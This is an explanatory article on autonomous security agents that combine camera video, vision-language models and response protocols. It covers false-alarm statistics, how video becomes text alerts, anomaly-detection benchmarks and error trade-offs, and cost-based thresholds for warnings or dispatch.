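# Autonomous security agents that combine computer vision and generative AI: what they can do and how far they can be trusted

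## What an autonomous security agent is and what it replaces

An autonomous security agent is software that monitors the cameras and other sensors at a physical site, uses vision models and generative models to judge events there, and carries out at least some responses without asking a person. A vision model identifies objects or activities in an image, and a generative model produces text or images on request, as chatbots do. The agent may speak to a trespasser through a loudspeaker, close an alarm as harmless, or pass an event to someone who can send help. An early commercial example is AI Operator, launched in March 2025 by Hakimo, a company in Menlo Park, California, whose customers include apartment buildings, car dealerships, construction sites and large companies. Autonomous security agents take over work that sensors, remote monitoring staff, guards and police officers have shared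 for decades, and much of the case for using them is that the older arrangement performs badly.

### The older alarm chain

At two in the morning, a man climbs the fence of a car dealership and walks along a row of pickup trucks, trying the door handles. He sets off a motion sensor, or a camera with a simple rule to send an alert if anything the size of a person crosses a line after closing time. The device signals a monitoring centre, where people review alarms from many sites. The centre may be far away. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2011), a guide for police funded by the US Justice Department, gives the example of a company in Texas with tens of thousands of customers in Utah. The centre's staff telephone the owner. If nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong code, they call the police and expect them to come.

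In the basic version of this chain, nobody needs to have seen the man. The operator knows which sensor tripped and when, and the police dispatcher learns an address. Each telephone call also takes time, and Sampson notes that police and insurers in New South Wales have reported that most burglaries are over within five minutes.

The greater problem is that the signal is nearly always wrong. Sampson estimates that 94 to 98 percent of US alarm calls are false, and more in some places. *Monitored Alarms*, a more recent official count from the Seattle Police Department, reports that of about 13,000 burglary alarm calls to the city's 911 centre in 2023, fewer than 4 percent involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a written report. The problem is not new. London's Metropolitan Police dealt with 210,213 such calls in 1984, of which 98.9 percent proved false, according to a minister's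 answer in Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament.

These shares depend on what a police force counts as false. Seattle's municipal code broadly counts an alarm as false if neither an officer's visit nor an owner's report points to a crime and no witness has confirmed a need for police. It also counts calls that the monitoring company cancels. If the man at the dealership heard a patrol car and went back over the fence without breaking anything, a definition like Seattle's would probably count the alarm as false. The 94 to 98 percent therefore includes some real intrusions, but they probably make up little of it, given the causes that Sampson lists: wrong keypad codes, open doors, wandering pets, helium balloons, and sensors of the wrong type or in the wrong place. Business premises have false alarm rates up to three times as high as homes because more people share the job of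 setting the alarm and the systems are more complicated. Each false call takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers.

Many police forces now follow a rule called verified response, which requires someone to confirm a break-in, in person or by video, before officers will attend. The City of Milwaukee's *Burglar Alarm Policy* reports that before the city adopted the rule in September 2004, its police went to about 30,000 burglar alarms a year, 97 percent of them false. Afterwards they went to about 800 a year, 70 percent of them false, even though a private guard had checked first. Police made far fewer wasted trips, but the percentages imply that the number of real crimes among the calls also fell, from about 900 a year to about 240. The figures don't show whether Milwaukee had fewer burglaries by then or the guards arrived too late to find anything.

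Other cities have different rules. Seattle's police respond if there is audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness, but not to a sensor or motion signal alone. In Los Angeles, according to the LAPD's *Alarm Section*, an address that has had two false alarms within a year needs verification before a dispatcher will assign a patrol car. Without it, the call goes out over the radio and any free unit may take it. Security Business (2025), a trade magazine, counts roughly 20 major US cities where police decline some alarms, and says the practice is spreading. Sampson had already counted 20 to 25 cities with verified response by 2011, so the practice may be spreading more slowly than the industry fears, although the two counts may not cover the same policies. Some in policing dislike the practice. Frank Borelli, a retired officer, told the magazine that police should still respond, even though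 99 percent of the alarms in his career were false.

If the police will not check an alarm, someone else must, which means either paying a guard to be on site or waiting for one to arrive. RSPNDR, a company that sends the nearest available private guard through a phone app, told Security Business that its US guards take on average a little under 20 minutes to arrive, by which time most burglars would be gone. Sellers of security software also say that good guards are scarce, which may well be true but also helps them sell their products. Microphones are a poor substitute for a visit. Sampson reports that in four police forces' own reviews, between 80 and 96 percent of alarms that an operator had checked by sound were still false. The dealership's cameras, however, have been pointing at the man the whole time. Anyone who can look at that video within seconds and describe it to a dispatcher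 has the evidence that a force like Seattle's asks for.

### What Hakimo launched

Hakimo (2025) announced AI Operator on 27 March 2025, along with $10.5 million of new investment. According to the company's release, published by SecurityInfoWatch as *Hakimo secures $10.5M to transform physical security with human-like autonomous security agent*, the system monitors a site's existing cameras and badge readers and detects any threat "that can be described in words". It then issues warnings over loudspeakers and carries out the site's standard procedures, with human operators stepping in only when necessary. Sam Joseph, Hakimo's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the agent also takes in signals from alarm systems and door sensors. Joseph said it looks for loitering, entry into restricted zones and tailgating (slipping through a secure door behind an authorized person), among other things.

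With an autonomous agent, the night at the dealership would go differently. The agent receives the video continuously, so no sensor has to trip first. The manager has written in ordinary English what to look for, perhaps "anyone on the lot after closing, especially anyone touching the cars". The agent matches the man to that description and follows the response protocol, the site's written instructions for each kind of event. A voice from a loudspeaker tells him that he is on private property and on camera. If he leaves, the matter may end there. If he stays, the agent escalates by passing the event to a person, who can watch the video and call for dispatch, which sends guards, police or other responders to the site.

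Dealerships were among the first customers. Rodrigo Duran, general manager of Kia Santa Maria, credited Hakimo in the release with a "drastic reduction in trespassing", and Joseph told VentureBeat that one dealership's monthly break-ins had stopped. These testimonials show that the product is in use and that some buyers like it, but they don't include before-and-after incident counts or a comparison with lots that had no agent.

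The phrase about threats that a customer can describe in words concerns what the customer may ask for. This system accepts a sentence where an older one offers a menu of rules, which makes it more flexible. But a system can accept the sentence "someone is behaving suspiciously near the service bay" and still recognise such behaviour badly. Only measurement can show how well it recognises what the customer describes.

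### Detector, vision-language model and agent

Sellers use "AI security" for at least three kinds of software. One is the detector, a vision model trained to find fixed classes of object, such as person, vehicle or handgun. Given a frame from the dealership's camera, it typically draws a box around the man, labels him "person" and adds a confidence score. It cannot distinguish a thief from the night cleaner, because those are not among its classes. Someone must add a rule about places and hours before it can trigger an alarm.

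A vision-language model, or VLM, is a generative model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An operator can ask it whether anyone in a clip is trying car doors. The same ability makes recorded video searchable. YesPress's profile of Hakimo lists a tool for searching video with phrases like "red car in parking lot" as a separate product from AI Operator. The search tool returns results, and a person decides what to do with them.

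An agent can act because it is connected to the loudspeaker, the alarm queue and perhaps the doors, and has a response protocol that specifies when to use them. Joseph says Hakimo is heading toward a system where a customer should be able to say "look out for X and do Y when you see X happening". Detectors and VLMs deal with X, but the ability to do Y makes the product an agent. It also changes the consequences of a mistake. A detector's error is a wrong box on a screen and a VLM's is a wrong sentence, but an agent's error may be ordering an employee off the premises over a loudspeaker or closing a break-in as harmless.

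Marketing tends to blur these distinctions. *The Convergence of Vision, Intelligence and Agency*, by James Connor of Ambient.ai, another seller of AI for security cameras, defines computer vision as "AI's ability to interpret and act on visual data in real time". This definition treats acting as part of computer vision, so a buyer who accepts it could wrongly take a detector's good results as evidence that an agent behaves well. Labels also change quickly. Vertex Ventures' *Hakimo, Leader in Physical AI, Secures $12M Round to Reach $32M*, an investor's announcement of a later funding round, applies the newer label "Physical AI" to the company that launched an "autonomous security agent" in 2025. It is safer to ask which parts of a site the software can operate than to rely on the seller's label.

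### Autonomy at each step

Autonomy is a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank rated each system on a single scale of ten levels, but one rating cannot show that a system does all of the watching and leaves every decision to a person.

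For a security site, the four functions are roughly detect, judge, choose and act. This mapping is close enough to compare the two versions of the night at the dealership, although a camera that reports "person" has already done some analysis.

| Step | Older alarm chain | AI Operator, as Hakimo describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Motion sensor or camera rule | Software, from live video and other sensors |
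| Judge | Monitoring operator, with the owner on the telephone | Software, against the customer's description |
| Choose | Monitoring operator, from the centre's procedures | Software, from the response protocol; a person, for escalated events |
| Act | Operator calls the police; officers or guards attend | Software gives warnings and closes nuisance alarms; people call emergency services |

Only the first row of the older chain was automated. In the agent's column, software and people share the last two rows, as in a case Joseph recounted to VentureBeat. The agent detected a person collapsing at a site in the middle of the night, with nobody else around, and escalated the incident. Hakimo's human operators then called 911. Joseph credits the system with saving a life, and if his account is right, the software and the operators share the credit.

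In standard usage, a system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop if the system acts while a person can watch and intervene. SiliconANGLE's *Hakimo secures $10.5M in new funding and launches autonomous AI security agent* (2025) describes Hakimo's services as human-in-the-loop and its new product as autonomous, and one of the company's investors praised the reliability of "humans-in-the-loop" in the launch release. Both descriptions can be true if they apply to different actions. A person was in the loop for the emergency call, but is at best on the loop for a loudspeaker warning that goes out without approval. Closing a nuisance alarm is harder to classify. Hakimo's *AI Operator*, the current product page, advertises that the agent resolves such alarms automatically so that only real threats reach the security team. If a site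 runs it exactly that way, the team has no chance to correct a wrongly closed alarm because they never see it.

Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. Here, the operator who once received every signal from the dealership, nearly all of them worthless, now receives only the few that software selects. This makes the job better in most respects, but it also makes the operator dependent on the software's selection.

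### Terms for the agent's errors

A false positive is an alert or response when there is no threat. For example, the agent might warn off a driver who has come to deliver new cars. That mistake reaches a member of the public before anyone can correct it.

A false negative, or missed threat, is a real threat that the system does not report. It generates no alert for anyone to review, so the dealership may not learn of a theft until morning, when staff find a car missing. Hakimo advertises a 90 percent reduction in false and irrelevant alerts, but this is the company's own figure and does not cover missed threats.

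A nuisance alarm occurs when a sensor works properly but detects something harmless, such as a fox on the lot or a salesman coming back for his phone. Police statistics generally count both nuisance alarms and equipment faults as "false", although better judgement of the video would help mainly with nuisance alarms.

The base rate is the share of observed events that are real threats. On a dealership's lot it is very low, since cats, headlights, rain and employees far outnumber thieves. It depends on the site and its surroundings, so a better model does not by itself raise it.

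Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats. Sampson counts 2 to 6 percent of alarm calls as genuine, and Milwaukee reached 30 percent once guards checked first. Both figures measure precision. A system that reports only the clearest cases will usually have high precision, but it may miss the man who quietly tries door handles at the dark end of the row.

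## How the agent turns video into a description of events

The agent receives video of the man trying door handles at the dealership as a stream of still pictures, often 30 a second from each camera. Before it can apply an instruction about trespassers, it has to turn those pictures into a statement such as "a person is walking between parked trucks and pulling at their doors". A common design samples frames from the video, runs a lightweight detector on them, uses a rule to select short clips, queries a VLM about each clip, and saves the answers as text.

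### From frames to a text record

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design of this kind that other companies can adapt. *Blueprint Deep Dive* covers the version for building security, and *Alert Verification* covers a more general one. NVIDIA wrote both about software that runs on its own processors, so they are good evidence of how the parts fit together but weaker evidence of how well they work.

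The detector, a model called RT-DETR in the building-security version, examines every frame, or every other frame on small devices. A tracker then links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next, so that the system treats the man as the same person as he walks along the row, rather than as a new person 30 times a second. This stage outputs a list of objects, positions and times, with no pictures.

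The software applies rules to that list. NVIDIA's ready-made rules raise an alert when too many people are in view or when someone tailgates through a door. A dealership could set the limit at zero people after closing time. When a rule raises an alert, the software fetches the matching stretch of recorded video. NVIDIA sets longer clips for tailgating because a very short clip might show a person walking through an open door but leave out the colleague who badged in just before.

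A VLM is used only after a rule has raised an alert. In this blueprint it has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. It receives selected frames and a written question about that type of alert, then confirms or rejects the alert. NVIDIA suggests prompts that also ask the model to describe the place, including any gates and badge scanners, and the people, including whether they showed proof of authorization. The general version stores the raw detections, the rule's alerts and the VLM's verdicts as separate searchable records. A language model can then use these records to answer an operator's questions or write a report.

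NVIDIA presents the VLM check as a way to reduce false positives, and it may well do that. But the VLM receives only the clips that the earlier steps flag, so it can't recover anything those steps missed. If the detector overlooks the man because he is crouching behind a truck, no rule fires, no clip reaches the VLM, and the system records no event.

### Why the VLM usually sees only selected clips

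VLMs are slower than detectors and use more memory. In *Cerberus*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) timed both on the same graphics processor, using ten frames, which a camera produces in a third of a second. A detector called YOLOv10-L processed them in 0.43 seconds. Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, took 8.48 seconds and used about 20 times as much memory.

They use a cascade, in which a fast filter discards ordinary frames and passes the rest to the VLM. If the filter takes T_C seconds per frame, the VLM takes T_F seconds, and the filter passes on a share ρ of the frames, the system can process 1 / (T_C + ρ × T_F) frames a second. When ρ is small, the speed depends almost entirely on the filter. With anomalies in 1 percent of frames, their system ran about 150 times faster than a VLM applied to every frame, and its accuracy score fell by 2.8 percent.

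Suppose a company has 500 cameras, each recording 30 frames a second. Suppose also that the VLM needs only 8 frames per second of video, the rate NVIDIA uses in its tests, and that the detector and rule pick out six ten-second clips per camera per hour.

| What the software processes | Frames per second, 500 cameras |
|---|---|
| Everything the cameras record | 15,000 |
| VLM on every stream, at 8 frames a second | 4,000 |
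| VLM on selected clips only | 67 |

Selection leaves 3,000 clips an hour, or 240,000 frames, which is less than 0.5 percent of what the cameras record. At the speed Zheng and colleagues measured, the company would need about 3,400 graphics processors to run the VLM on every stream and 57 to run it on the selected clips.

NVIDIA's measurements make the gap look much smaller. *RTVI-VLM Performance* reports that a single processor handled up to 51 live streams when the VLM answered one yes-or-no question, and 33 when it wrote a caption. The yes-or-no result is about the same as the best result for a fixed-class detector in NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance*, which is 50 streams per processor. At that rate, and with the spare capacity NVIDIA recommends, about a dozen processors could put one yes-or-no question to all 500 cameras around the clock. The test conditions were favourable, because the VLM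 received small pictures and produced one-word answers on well-tuned software. A site with 20 things to look for would need a longer question or more passes over the video. Still, the need to save computing power is a weaker reason for selecting clips than it was a year or two ago, at least for simple questions.

Selecting clips for the VLM also saves less computation the more often the rule triggers. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance* reports hour-long tests of the company's whole chain. With RT-DETR, the system verified about five alerts a minute on each stream in most runs. At that rate, with ten-second clips, the VLM would process most of the video. NVIDIA warns that the detector can produce alerts faster than the VLM can check them, which makes the backlog and the delay grow sharply. A busy site can expect this when activity is highest.

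When the chain kept up, its delay averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds with RT-DETR and yes-or-no answers. With Grounding DINO, a more flexible detector that accepts typed object names, the average was between about 5 and 10 seconds, and in single-stream tests the slowest 1 percent of alerts took nearly a minute. When the VLM is used continuously, the software has to collect ten seconds of video before querying it. Under full load the answer took another 3.6 seconds on average, so an act at the start of a chunk could go unreported for almost 14 seconds. All but the slowest of these delays are short compared with the 20 minutes a private guard may take to arrive.

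Barra (2025), in *Introducing Ambient Pulsar*, says that Ambient.ai's own VLM, Pulsar, processes every frame instead of a selection and keeps track of context over time. Ambient.ai trained it on more than a million hours of video from business premises and runs it on a device at the customer's site. Palan (2026), in *Optimizing Ambient Pulsar Performance*, says that each device handles dozens of streams, but that the delay per scene rises as streams are added. Neither source gives a frame rate or picture size, so "every frame" is hard to compare with NVIDIA's figures.

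The company's page *Agentic Physical Security* puts the price below $100 a month per stream, against more than $5,000 for a general-purpose model in the cloud. For 500 cameras, that would be less than $50,000 a month instead of more than $2.5 million. The same page claims 81 percent accuracy on security tasks, and Barra claims better results than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading general-purpose models of 2025. These are the seller's claims, and *Inside Ambient Pulsar* (2026), a company white paper, bases its claim of frontier-level performance on a benchmark that Ambient.ai devised. The 81 percent figure is also of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many of the test scenes contained a threat, or which kinds of mistakes made up the other 19 percent.

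### How a sentence becomes a test on video

Suppose that the dealership installs electric chargers and the manager types "someone cutting a charging cable". In NVIDIA's general version, this request would become a few lines of configuration. One line names the objects that Grounding DINO should look for. The default is "person", with a confidence of at least 0.5. Another line specifies which objects should trigger an alert under the rule. The request becomes the question sent to the VLM with every clip, perhaps "Is a person cutting the cable of a vehicle charger? Answer yes or no." The software files the alert according to the answer.

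Behind the word is a number. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and software can compare the scores of two words directly. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance*, compare "abnormal", with score z_a, and "normal", with score z_n:

p = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_a) + exp(z_n))

If the two scores are equal, p is 0.5. If "abnormal" leads by 2, p is about 0.88. A site can choose how high p must be before the system reports anything. However, p only compares the model's scores for two words and may not match the real chance of a crime.

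A test that needs less computation uses CLIP, a type of model that turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description end up close together. The software measures how close the clip is to "a person cutting a charging cable" and to descriptions of ordinary activity, and it reports the clip if the cable-cutting description is closer by some margin. CLIP doesn't produce a written answer or explanation, but it is fast, so designers often use it to filter clips before the VLM.

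Training a detector for the same event would take much longer, because someone would have to collect and label many videos of people cutting cables, train the model and test it on videos it had not seen. Zheng and colleagues point out that a more complicated event, such as one person chasing another with a weapon, used to require an engineer to connect a motion detector, object detectors, an action recognizer and a tracker by hand. Describing the event in a sentence replaces that work, but it doesn't provide the measured error rate that comes from testing a trained detector.

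Yin and colleagues also note that a model may recognize what a hazard looks like without being able to tell whether one is occurring. A technician replacing a cable looks much like a thief removing one. Their method therefore gives the VLM eight types of hazard, each paired with a harmless event that looks similar. For a vehicle hazard, the VLM must distinguish an impact or loss of control from controlled braking or parking. It sees the two seconds being judged and the intervals before and after. It should accept the hazard only if the event is visible in those two seconds and neither ordinary activity nor the harmless lookalike explains it.

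A list of requests also covers only what its writer thought of. When Zheng and colleagues had a language model list possible anomalies and then matched video against the list, they found only 27 percent of the anomalies in footage from ShanghaiTech, a standard test set, and 22 percent in a harder set filmed on a university campus. In their own system, a VLM instead describes ordinary footage from a site, a language model condenses the descriptions into rules about what is normal there, and the system looks for departures from those rules. A manager can still add particular events to watch for.

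### Research on video anomaly detection

Researchers have studied a version of this problem for years under the name video anomaly detection, which means finding unusual events in a video and identifying when they occur. A method gives each short interval a score between 0 and 1, and researchers compare the scores with human labels that mark which frames are abnormal.

Most papers use two collections of video, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. UCF-Crime has 1,900 surveillance videos totaling 128 hours and covers 13 kinds of event, including burglary, shoplifting, arson and road accidents. XD-Violence has 4,754 videos totaling 217 hours, according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026), and mixes surveillance footage with films and online clips. UCF-Crime is closer to a security agent's work because films have camera work and editing that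 security footage lacks.

Papers usually score methods on UCF-Crime by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of abnormal frames a method catches against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100. XD-Violence papers mostly report average precision, which summarizes how precise a method's alerts remain as it catches more of the abnormal frames.

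Sultani, Chen and Shah, who introduced UCF-Crime in 2018, trained a model to score how abnormal each video segment was. They labelled each training video only as containing a crime or not, without marking individual frames. Their method compared the highest-scoring segment of a crime video with that of a normal video, and adjusted the model until the first scored higher. Many later methods refined this idea, but each learned what counts as abnormal from its training videos, so a new kind of site could require new videos and more training.

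LAVAD, which Zanella and colleagues published in 2024, needs no such training. One model captions each frame, a second discards captions that match the images poorly, and a language model uses the captions from a period of time to estimate how abnormal the events are. VERA, a 2025 method by Ye, Liu and He, leaves the VLM unchanged and uses roughly labelled videos to find which questions to include in its prompt. Agentic methods let a model choose what to examine next. QVAD uses an agent to question a small vision model, and PANDA gives a single agent tools, a way to look up information and a step for reconsidering its answer.

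The table combines results from *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025), which introduced ReCoVAD, and *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), which collected scores for the agentic methods. None of these methods trains a scorer on labelled anomaly videos.

| Method | UCF-Crime, AUC (%) | XD-Violence, average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 53.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked directly | 79.2 | 55.2 |
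| LAVAD | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| ReCoVAD | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| QVAD | – | 68.5 |
| PANDA | – | 70.2 |

On surveillance footage, LAVAD's chain of models scores only about one point higher than a newer VLM asked a single question. ReCoVAD gains two more points, and its main achievement may be sending only 19,797 frames to large models, compared with LAVAD's 69,344. Yin and colleagues (2026) report the best training-free scores on three test sets, and Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *MoG-VLM*, report improving on the previous best for XD-Violence by 0.57 percent while running 1.31 times faster. Much of the recent effort has gone into choosing which frames to send to a VLM, a problem commercial designers also work on.

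*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* reports that agents tend to stop examining a video too early, a fault that earlier researchers had seen in an agent trained for the task. The paper also notes that the training-free methods hardly use sound, although a breaking window may be easier to hear than to see.

Some higher scores come from an easier task. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists a trained method with an AUC of 91.3 percent on UCF-Crime, but that method scores whole videos. It has to decide only whether a crime occurs somewhere in the recording, so its AUC isn't comparable with frame-by-frame scores.

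### Why a high AUC says little about alarms per day

AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, but a security site has to pick one. Most thresholds are useless to it, since no monitoring centre could work with one that flags a third of normal frames. Two methods with the same AUC can behave very differently at the few thresholds where false positives are rare. In the text-matching test by Zheng and colleagues, a method with an AUC of 78 percent found only 27 percent of the anomalies in ShanghaiTech.

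The score also doesn't account for how rare threats are. *MoniTor* (2025) reports that the test portion of UCF-Crime contains 150 normal videos and 140 with a crime, whereas crimes would appear in a far smaller share of a real dealership's recordings. A method that wrongly flags 1 percent of two-second intervals could still have an excellent AUC, but it would raise 432 false flags a day on a single camera. Some researchers therefore also report a false alarm rate, which *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines as the percentage of normal frames that a method marks as abnormal. This is closer to what a buyer needs, but an alarm usually covers many frames, so the number of false alarms also depends on how the product groups frames.

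### VESSI and the trade between misses and false alerts

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to an agent's daily work. Their software takes one frame per second from a recording and asks a VLM about a particular crime, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It words the question in three ways, from direct to indirect. Any answer other than yes or no counts as unclear and triggers no alert. The software logs each answer with the time, the question, the model and a confidence value, and saves the most confident positives for a person to review.

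One study tested four models on 950 crime videos from UCF-Crime. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, and all were released between 2023 and 2025. The researchers asked the models only about the crime each video was supposed to contain, then labelled 5,909 frames by hand to check whether that crime was recognizable in each one. As a control, they asked the models about all 13 crimes in 50 normal videos, where every yes counted as a false alert.

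| Model | Crime videos with at least one yes | Yes when the crime was recognizable | Yes when it was not | Yes on frames from normal videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.9% | 25.4% | 6.4% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.1% | 40.7% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 95.6% | 78.3% | 55.0% | 17.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.1% | 94.7% | 82.0% | 41.9% |

The first column of results is the least informative. InstructBLIP detected something in 99 percent of the crime videos because it answered yes to nearly everything. The gap between the second and third columns is similar for the other three models (19 to 23 points), so they differ less in their ability to recognize a crime than in how readily they answer yes. Cavasin and colleagues rank Qwen2.5-VL first on a combined score that rewards speed and penalizes frequent alerts. A jewellery shop more worried about a missed robbery than wasted staff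 time might prefer a different weighting.

Qwen2.5-VL missed three-quarters of the frames in which a person could recognize the crime. It can still detect a crime after missing most of these frames, because one positive answer is enough. But its misses cluster, since neighbouring frames share the same bad angle and blur. If the misses were independent, the model would almost certainly detect a crime visible for 20 seconds. It gave no positive answer for about a third of the crime videos, which last two minutes on average, although in some of them the crime may have happened out of view.

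In the ordinary footage used as a control, the cautious model, Qwen2.5-VL, raised a false alert on fewer than one frame in a thousand. Its false-positive rate was higher within the crime videos, probably because frames just before or after a crime look suspicious even to people. Each frame took about 145 milliseconds, roughly a sixth of the time that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, likely in part because a yes or no takes less time to generate than a description.

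Newer models may do better than these four, and larger ones very probably would. The comparison is still relevant to products that run on a site's own hardware, because NVIDIA's building-security blueprint uses a VLM of nearly the same size.

### How the software misses things and makes things up

The VLM can fail to confirm events that happen far from the camera. In NVIDIA's speed tests, it receives images of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking a full high-definition frame to that size removes about nine-tenths of the pixels, so a man at the far end of the lot who was 100 pixels tall becomes about 40 pixels tall, and his hand on the door handle may be two or three pixels wide. NVIDIA's detector works from the high-definition stream and may still find him, but the VLM that checks the alert has too little detail to confirm it.

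VLMs also tend to overlook small objects when larger ones are in view. Zheng and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL a street scene and asked whether any vehicle was breaking the traffic rules. The model focused on a prominent car and a stop sign and missed a white car in the distance that was driving the wrong way. They attribute such errors to training on captions, which usually describe whatever is big, bright and central in a picture. To reduce them, they highlight moving regions before the VLM processes the scene. *Zoom In, Reason Out* (2026), a study of expressway cameras, uses a lightweight motion model to find vehicles that move abnormally and directs the VLM to that part of the picture. It produces an explanation in a little over three seconds. Both methods depend on motion, so they help less with a man sitting still in the dark.

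Cavasin and colleagues examined the frames on which their models and human labels disagreed, and found people partly hidden behind objects, events outside the camera's view, overlapping activities and frozen frames. They also list motion blur and poor visibility as limits of the footage. Low light makes several of these problems worse, because cameras need longer exposures, which blur moving people, and infrared night modes remove colour. The UCF-Crime scores given here don't separate night from day, so a dealer who mainly wants protection after closing time can't get a night-time error rate from them.

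The agent misses other events because they happen between frames. At one frame per second, an action that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30 percent chance of being captured. Qwen2.5-VL returned "yes" at least once in 87 percent of the robbery videos but in only 23 percent of the shooting videos, and LLaVA-1.5 also did worst on shootings. This may be because gunshots are brief and handguns are small, but Cavasin and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Filters can also remove relevant frames. The CLIP filter that Zheng and colleagues tried on ShanghaiTech discarded more than half of the frames before they reached the VLM, including just under 5 percent of the abnormal ones.

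The opposite failure is invented detail, which researchers call hallucination. When asked about crimes in frames from normal videos, InstructBLIP answered yes for 42 percent of the frames. The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed "something that could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 replied "uncertain" for 80 percent of the hand-labelled frames. A manager who rewrites a request to make it clearer could unknowingly change how often the agent raises an alert.

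Invented details are harder to catch once they are in text. In a system like LAVAD, the language model that assesses the scene receives only captions, so if a caption describes a phone as a gun, the model can't check it against the image. LAVAD reduces this risk by comparing captions with the frames first. VESSI keeps each shortlisted frame beside the model's answer so that a police officer can check the original. The confidence value can't replace that check, because it reflects the probability the model assigned to the words it produced, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

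## How the agent decides whether something is a threat

A description such as "a man is walking along a row of trucks and pulling at the door handles" doesn't show whether anything is wrong. At two in the morning the man may well be a thief, but he could also be a customer who has come to collect his truck from service after a late shift and can't find it among six others of the same colour. To choose between these explanations, the agent gives a generative model the description and other facts about the site. The model returns a judgement and a proposed response, and the agent's software either carries out the response or holds it back.

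### What the model receives and returns

Companies that sell these agents publish little about how the agents identify threats. Dell's *Agentic AI*, a marketing page, says that the software uses context to make decisions, leaves sensitive cases to people and logs a reason for every action. Dell gives no measurements and doesn't say what the context includes. The example below is therefore invented, but it uses camera, badge and door-sensor data, which Hakimo has said its agent takes in.

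| Input | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One adult tries the handles of four trucks in 40 seconds | Theft, or an owner who can't find his truck |
| Time | 2:07 a.m. on a Sunday, site closed | Few people have a reason to be there |
| Zone | Service parking, away from the cars for sale | An owner is more plausible here |
| Door and badge records | No staff badge since 9:40 p.m.; a customer's code opened the key locker at 2:04 | Probably an owner |
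| Earlier events | Two thefts from vehicles this month | Theft is more likely than usual |
| Response protocol | Speak to anyone touching vehicles after closing; escalate if the person stays or has tools | Which responses the site allows |

The model might return a low threat level, with a 5 percent chance of theft, and a reason: "tries several handles, but a customer's code opened the key locker three minutes earlier". It would add a tool call, which is short structured text that names an action and its settings, such as "play greeting and warning, loudspeaker 3". The model only writes this text. Ordinary software reads it and operates the loudspeaker, so a designer can add checks between the model's output and the action.

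*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) describes one way to build such checks. Ortiz required Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer questions about video in four fixed fields: the answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, a flag for declining to answer, and the range of frames that supported the answer. A separate program withheld the answer if it couldn't read the output, if the model had chosen no answer, or if the confidence was missing or too low. The program recorded the model's flag but didn't rely on it. In a security agent, a similar program could hold a tool call and pass the event to a person, who could go straight to the listed frames.

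Errors in the inputs carry over into the agent's judgement. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested video systems on 27 recordings from UK police body-worn cameras, and the footage didn't support 13.6 percent of the events the leading system reported. Missing records can do as much damage. If the connection to the key locker fails, the model may receive "no locker activity" when the activity is actually unknown. Without the evidence that a customer had just collected a key, the model might reasonably raise its estimate of the chance of theft from 5 percent to 40 percent.

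### When acting costs less than holding back

How likely a theft has to be before the agent should act depends on the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the probability of a threat, C_FP the cost of responding when there is none, and C_FN the cost of failing to respond when there is one. Acting is a mistake only if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake only if there is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

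p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the agent should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The harm from each mistake can be measured in any unit, because only the ratio between harms matters. Suppose a wrong spoken warning does 1 unit of harm, and a theft that a warning would have prevented does 50. Suppose also that sending armed officers to an innocent person does 500 units of harm, and failing to send them to a real threat does 1,000.

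| Response | Act when p is above | Cost of acting / holding at p = 5% | Cost of acting / holding at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken warning | 2% | 0.95 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 20 |
| Armed dispatch | 33% | 475 / 50 | 300 / 400 |

If the agent has the locker record, it should speak to the man and not call the police, but without the record the same rule would lead it to send armed officers to a customer looking for his truck. The low threshold for speaking also means that most people who hear a warning may be innocent. If every event had a 5 percent chance of being a theft, the rule would still favour giving a warning each time, and 19 of 20 warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

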